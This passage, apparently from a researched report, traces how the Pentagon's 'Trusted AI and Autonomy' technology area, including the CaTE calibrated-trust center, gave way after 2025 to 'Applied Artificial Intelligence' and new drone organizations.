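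It is also hard to say how much of this was due to Sablon's office. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI enabled UAV trials* quoted her for the American side, which suggests a leading role, but the British announcement lists seven American participants, including the CDAO and laboratories of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The trials also continued after the Pentagon dropped the label, with one on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. Sablon may have helped start the cooperation, but by then it evidently did not depend on the label.

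### The center for calibrated trust

The project most closely tied to the label was the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. Sablon announced it in August 2023 as a pilot that would start before the end of September with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. She had money to continue it through fiscal year 2024 and hoped for more in 2025. The day before her announcement, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The department had therefore set a deadline for fielding such systems when it was only starting to work out how to measure trust in them.

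CaTE was based at the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The under secretary for research and engineering already sponsored the institute, which is a federally funded research center. Sablon's 2023 slides also list an academic center for testing autonomous systems as part of CaTE but do not name a university. She had said a month earlier that a public call for academic proposals was still to come.

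The center was to develop standard ways of producing evidence that an AI system works and of measuring whether people trust it to the right degree. When the center opened, there were no established standards for measuring such calibrated trust, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. Sablon wanted companies to know in advance what the department would expect of them. She also wanted developers, testers and buyers to work on the problem together, and soldiers to take part from the design stage.

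An invented example shows what such a measurement involves. Suppose software on a drone flags vehicles as enemy missile launchers, and an operator confirms or rejects each flag. In open desert, 95 of every 100 flags are correct, but only 60 are in towns, where crews hide launchers among trucks.

An operator who learned to use the software in the desert might trust it too much in a town and go on confirming 95 of every 100 flags there. At least 35 of those would be wrong, and some of the vehicles might be civilian. Another operator, who has seen the software fail in a town, might trust it too little in the desert and confirm only 50 of every 100 flags, rejecting at least 45 real launchers. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) describes the same two problems in general terms, as inadequate oversight when trust is too high and a less effective mission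 when it is too low.

A good test would record whether the operator rejects the particular flags that are mistaken. Comparing how often the software is right in each setting with how often the operator accepts its answer is not enough. In the town, where the software is right 60% of the time, an operator who confirmed 60 of every 100 flags at random would match its accuracy exactly, but about 24 of those 60 would be wrong. Asking operators what they think of the software would also help, because someone might reject a flag out of caution about civilians rather than distrust of the software.

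CaTE's researchers both watched soldiers and asked them questions. An Army laboratory gathered data from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles and simulations, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues. The researchers wrote a survey specifically about trust in AI weapons. They also filmed soldiers using real systems during a live exercise, then built a virtual version with the same terrain and controllers. There they can repeat a situation many times and make the AI fail on purpose, which would be dangerous with real weapons. A sample of that size is enough to find out whether a survey makes sense to its users, but probably too small to set standards for many kinds of weapons and units.

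In April 2025 the institute published a CaTE guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The guidebook covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it. It appeared about four months before Replicator's deadline.

In August 2025, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, at least three of whom worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, published a second report, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*. It explained step by step how developers can prepare data so that the resulting system deserves trust, and it covered each method's strengths and weaknesses and the free software available for it. An earlier paper, *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial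 Intelligence* (Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, 2024), had argued that developers should consider where a system will be used when they divide their data. If the launcher software's training and test pictures all came from the desert, its developers would get a high test score but learn little about how the software performs in towns.

After two years of work, there was still no complete, accepted way to check whether operators would trust an autonomous weapon to the right degree. In September 2025 the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on testing systems during development, stated that the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines were "not yet comprehensive or mature". That is a fair result for a $20 million pilot on a hard problem, and CaTE did leave testers with more guidance than they had in 2023.

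### The count of 83 transitions

In slides from May 2024, Holliday made the largest claim for the area, "83+ successful transitions". He reported more than 310 transitions "in last 3 years" across all the office's technology areas. His figure for Trusted AI and Autonomy was the highest he gave for any single area, ahead of microelectronics (43), space (34), hypersonics (22) and directed energy (9).

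These numbers are hard to compare because a small piece of software and a hypersonic missile each count as one transition. Software is also usually quicker and cheaper to deliver. If the 83 cover the same three years as the total, the count began around May 2021, about nine months before Shyu created the merged area.

A project could also count as a "transition" before it was in use. Of the 310 transitions, 60 percent had already reached military users, while the other 40 percent were in formal acquisition programs for future delivery. If the same proportions held for AI and autonomy, about 33 of the 83 had not yet reached users. Some might never reach them. The hypersonics slide lists the Air Force's ARRW missile as a transition, but a presenter's note on it reads "there is no plan to transition it into operations".

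Holliday gave five examples for Trusted AI and Autonomy, and credited each to an organization other than Sablon's office.

| Example | What it was for | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Skyborg, with Golden Horde | Linking crewed aircraft, drones and munitions | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Semantic Forensics | Detecting faked media and tracing its origin | DARPA |
| Sail drones | Watching the sea for long periods with wind-powered craft | Defense Innovation Unit |
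| Lionfish | Recognizing mines with AI on a small underwater drone | Defense Innovation Unit and Naval Sea Systems Command |
| LOCUST | Launching swarms of attack drones from underwater drones | Office of Naval Research |

Only DARPA belonged to the under secretary's organization on Holliday's own chart, and it reported to Shyu separately from Holliday and Sablon. The Air Force and Navy funded and ran their own laboratories. The examples are real work on AI and autonomy, but they would fit just as well under the two headings the department used before 2022.

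Sablon's advice may still have helped some of the five projects. But crediting the label with a transition would require evidence that the project got more money, moved faster or found a user because of something her office did. Holliday's slides do not provide that evidence for any of the five.

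## The November 2025 list: Applied Artificial Intelligence takes its place

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took over the research and engineering office in 2025 and inherited Shyu's 14 areas. He soon gained control of the CDAO, the Pentagon's main office for putting AI to use, which neither Griffin nor Shyu had controlled. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg gave the research office "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO, DefenseScoop reported. The CDAO had previously reported directly to Feinberg. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the department to adopt more AI.

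Some former officials worried that the move could look like a demotion for the CDAO, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Michael answered, in Breaking Defense's *DoD R&E chief says Pentagon will trim 'critical technology' list*, that a larger organization should have "the muscle and the wherewithal" to develop AI further and form bigger partnerships with the companies behind chatbots. The CDAO's Andrew Mapes said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had, if anything, made AI "more prominent", and that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office. Mapes helped to run the CDAO, so his statement is weak evidence about AI's prominence, but he was well placed to know about the business office.

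The transfer also put Sablon's work and the CDAO's under the same under secretary, Michael. Sablon and the CDAO both had a part in testing AI, and Michael could now decide how to divide that testing between them.

### From 14 areas to six

Later in August, Michael told a defense industry conference that the list of critical technology areas would shrink. He complained that everyone who took the job added areas without removing any, so "the criticality gets diluted". This described Shyu accurately, and she had said much the same about her own list. It described Griffin less so, since he had dropped nuclear modernization and missile defense.

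Michael set out the new list in a memo dated 13 November 2025 and announced it on 17 November. President Trump had by then authorized the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War, so the memo came from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, or OUSW(R&E). The six areas were:

- Applied Artificial Intelligence;
- Biomanufacturing, which uses living organisms to make materials such as lubricants;
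- Contested Logistics Technologies, for supplying forces that are under attack;
- Quantum and Battlefield Information Dominance, for communicating and navigating despite enemy jamming;
- Scaled Directed Energy, meaning laser and microwave weapons in large numbers;
- Scaled Hypersonics, meaning hypersonic weapons in large numbers.

Trevor Tiedeman, a spokesman for the office, said in Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* that Michael had judged the 14 old areas by three criteria. An area had to match Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's priorities, suit "sprints", and need coordination across the department by someone as senior as an under secretary. The last criterion presumably counted against technologies that the Army, Navy and Air Force could manage on their own.

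A sprint is a project with set milestones that should deliver usable technology within 12 to 36 months. Griffin's 2018 roadmaps had aimed at new weapons within a decade. Aerospace America reported that Michael told the August conference he wanted to move from roadmaps to sprints, and suggested that some areas, such as computer chips, might be better treated as long-range tasks. Michael planned to leave long-term innovation to DARPA and basic research to universities, according to *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025).

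AI meets these criteria easily, since the department can buy software from companies and put it on millions of computers within months. Research on trust fits them less well. A sprint could produce a survey or a testing tool, but after two years at CaTE the department still considered its measures for human-machine teams immature. Tiedeman did not grade individual areas in the remarks Breaking Defense quoted, so it is unclear whether this counted against the old name.

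### Whether 14 priorities amount to none

Michael said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* that "14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all". A former Pentagon technology official agreed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*, calling the six "a good list". The official thought some of the old areas, such as 5G, had been pet projects of Pentagon leaders, and that most of the others were "enablers" of the six and too broad to need the constant attention of the head of the office.

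This is a good argument if a priority is mainly a claim on a leader's time. An under secretary can follow six projects closely but probably not 14, particularly when the armed services are responsible for most of the work and the under secretary has to keep persuading them to do it.

But enablers are also the best argument for a broad list, because every AI system needs chips and most military ones need a network. A failure in either could stop several sprints at once. Section 217 requires a senior official and a roadmap only for critical areas, so with microelectronics dropped from the list, the office may no longer have to provide either for it. CNAS had also warned in 2020 that research suffers when priorities change with each new official, as they did again with Michael's list.

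The office tried to ease some of these concerns. Tiedeman said it would keep investing in "a broad set of technologies outside the focused list" and that no principal director would be reassigned out of the office. Michael had likewise promised in August that unlisted technologies would still get effort and money, and described a "pyramid hierarchy" with the critical areas at the top. This hierarchy is fairly close to the tiers CNAS had proposed.

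However, if the staff and spending stayed, the shorter list mostly changed what leaders paid attention to. Tiedeman also said that the sprints would direct funding toward the most urgent priorities, and that money would have to come from somewhere. The office gave no figures with the announcement to show how much money moved.

The new list was also broader than it looked. Tiedeman confirmed that the quantum area had absorbed two other areas from the old list, FutureG and Integrated Sensing and Cyber. As Breaking Defense pointed out, contested logistics is more a mission than a technology, and it could include almost anything that helps move supplies.

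The length of the list may have mattered less than who controlled the money. Under Griffin, some people with budgets "refused to execute" the roadmaps for the priorities, a second former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The former official said an effort was now under way to give each principal director some budget authority, but Michael had not announced such a change. With that authority, a director could get a good deal done even if the list had 14 areas.

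### How the description of AI changed

| | Trusted AI and Autonomy | Applied Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI, machine learning, and robots that need little human interaction | AI for command and control, intelligence, combat and office work |
| Aim | AI assurance and operational effectiveness | An "AI-First" department that makes better decisions and works more efficiently |
| Leader | Kimberly Sablon, who reviewed other people's programs | Cameron Stanley, who also runs the CDAO |
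| Time scale | None given | Sprints of 12 to 36 months |

In its one-page summary of the six areas, OUSW(R&E) (2025) promised to build AI into command-and-control systems to achieve "decision superiority", meaning better and faster decisions than the enemy's. Michael's memo was broader, saying AI would transform the department "from the enterprise-level, to intelligence synthesis and to warfighting" (quoted in the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy*, 2025). The description OUSD(R&E) later put on its website is about turning the department into an "AI-First" organization. None of these passages mentions trust, assurance or robots.

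Even before Michael's list, though, Holliday's office had posted a shortened version of the 2022 memo's paragraph on its website. This version kept the line about dominating future conflicts but left out the commitment to AI assurance.

Michael also agreed with Shyu that AI would come largely from companies. He told reporters in August that private industry was investing $200 billion to $300 billion a year in AI, and that the department should use it. But Shyu wanted evidence that the companies' products would work in war, while Michael was mainly concerned that hardly anyone in the department was using them. He said at the conference that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million people used an AI application in their jobs.

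Officials did not say publicly where the work on trusted AI and autonomy would go. Tiedeman's examples of consolidation all concerned the quantum area. DefenseScoop suggested that Applied Artificial Intelligence "could encompass" the old area, along with human-machine interfaces and advanced computing. Breaking Defense made a similar guess about the last two. DefenseScoop's inference is reasonable for AI software but weaker for autonomy, because the new description includes nothing about vehicles steering themselves.

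### Stanley and the AI sprints

On 29 January 2026 the office named Cameron Stanley as the senior official for Applied Artificial Intelligence, according to OUSW(R&E)'s *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department's Six CTAs* (2026). Stanley had recently become head of the CDAO. He had worked on national security at Amazon's cloud computing business and had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to use AI in military operations.

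This gave the post much more power. Sablon could advise the people who ran AI programs, but Stanley ran some of the largest himself. His results are hard to credit to the list, though, because he would have been running the same programs anyway as head of the CDAO.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the department had issued three memos on AI three weeks earlier, including a new strategy. OUSW(R&E) says the strategy has three pillars (warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations) and seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The first project on the CDAO's list is about drone swarms, so Stanley's office kept some work on autonomy.

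It is unclear how these projects relate to the sprints. The department had not released a detailed plan for the sprints by the end of January, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names 6 appointees to lead the CTO's top technology efforts*. A 12-month sprint that started with the new list would have ended in November 2026, but there seem to be no published results from an AI sprint. In August 2025, Michael proposed measuring progress by the number of users, the hours of work saved and whether AI was "making a difference in the fight".

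The department put more AI into use during this time. It launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring generative AI into the daily work of all 3 million personnel, according to OUSW(R&E). The Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software, also spread. Stanley said that by September 2026 it supported logistics, readiness and budgeting as well (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

But Maven is much older than the new list. Feinberg asked Michael for a Maven plan in August 2025, three months before Applied Artificial Intelligence became a technology area, and in 2026 the department's leaders ordered that Maven become a formal program of record. That request and that order are more likely causes of Maven's growth than the name of a technology area.

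In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on 13 November Stanley's office, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley stayed in charge, and the department said that existing programs would continue. Some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Trump's order applies to websites and job titles, so it would seem to require a new name for Applied Artificial Intelligence as well, but the department does not appear to have announced one. It also does not appear to have changed the other five areas or replaced any of the six leaders by early December 2026.

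### The work on trust in 2026

CaTE published two reports in 2025, but it is unclear whether it was still running in 2026. Some of the work could have continued without the center. Mezzacappa and colleagues explain that a laboratory of the Army's Armaments Center, which existed independently of CaTE, was given the job of developing standards for measuring trust in AI weapons. The AI trials with Britain and Australia also continued.

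Outsiders have little chance of checking whether work on assurance has continued. The critical technologies office that Holliday led under Shyu offers its roadmaps, plans and reports only to people with a department access card. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Office removed every name except Stanley and Mapes from its website during the redesign, and that spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied". With so little public information, the lack of news about assurance is only weak evidence that the work stopped.

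### Autonomy passes to the drone organizations

Autonomy left the list of critical technologies shortly before it became one of the department's most prominent concerns. On 1 July 2026 the department put unmanned and autonomous systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the new office took authority over drones away from the armed services. The Navy's MUSV, a medium-sized unmanned ship, was an exception, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

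On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger step, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces and combine buying them with using them in operations. Hegseth said in October that each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

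A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had developed unmanned systems. They report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November sets out a timetable, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes:

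- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December 2026, talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- by 7 January 2027, the nomination of a commander;
- by 1 October 2027, initial operations.

A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

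If the plan succeeds, autonomy will have far more institutional weight than it had in Sablon's portfolio. The new command is supposed to help buy drones, train people to operate them and send them into combat. The shorter technology list probably had little to do with these changes, since the department attributed the July reorganization to the administration's earlier decisions on drones, and Hegseth cited lessons from the war in Ukraine to justify the command.

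The reorganization separated AI from autonomy again. Stanley reports to Michael on AI, the drone manager reports to Feinberg, and Project Agincourt reports to Hegseth. This could make assurance harder, because if a drone's software learns to recognize targets, somebody has to test the software and the aircraft together, and the two may now belong to different organizations. The command's mission statement emphasizes speed, scale and cost, and does not mention testing or trust.

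The federal government as a whole still treats AI and autonomy as one field. The *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, updates a government-wide list of critical and emerging technologies that is separate from the Pentagon's. One of its 14 areas is "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy", whose 12 subfields include robotics, swarms and autonomous vehicles as well as large language models. Two other subfields, "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security", cover much of what Sablon had called robust AI, but none of the 12 is about whether operators trust a machine to the right degree.
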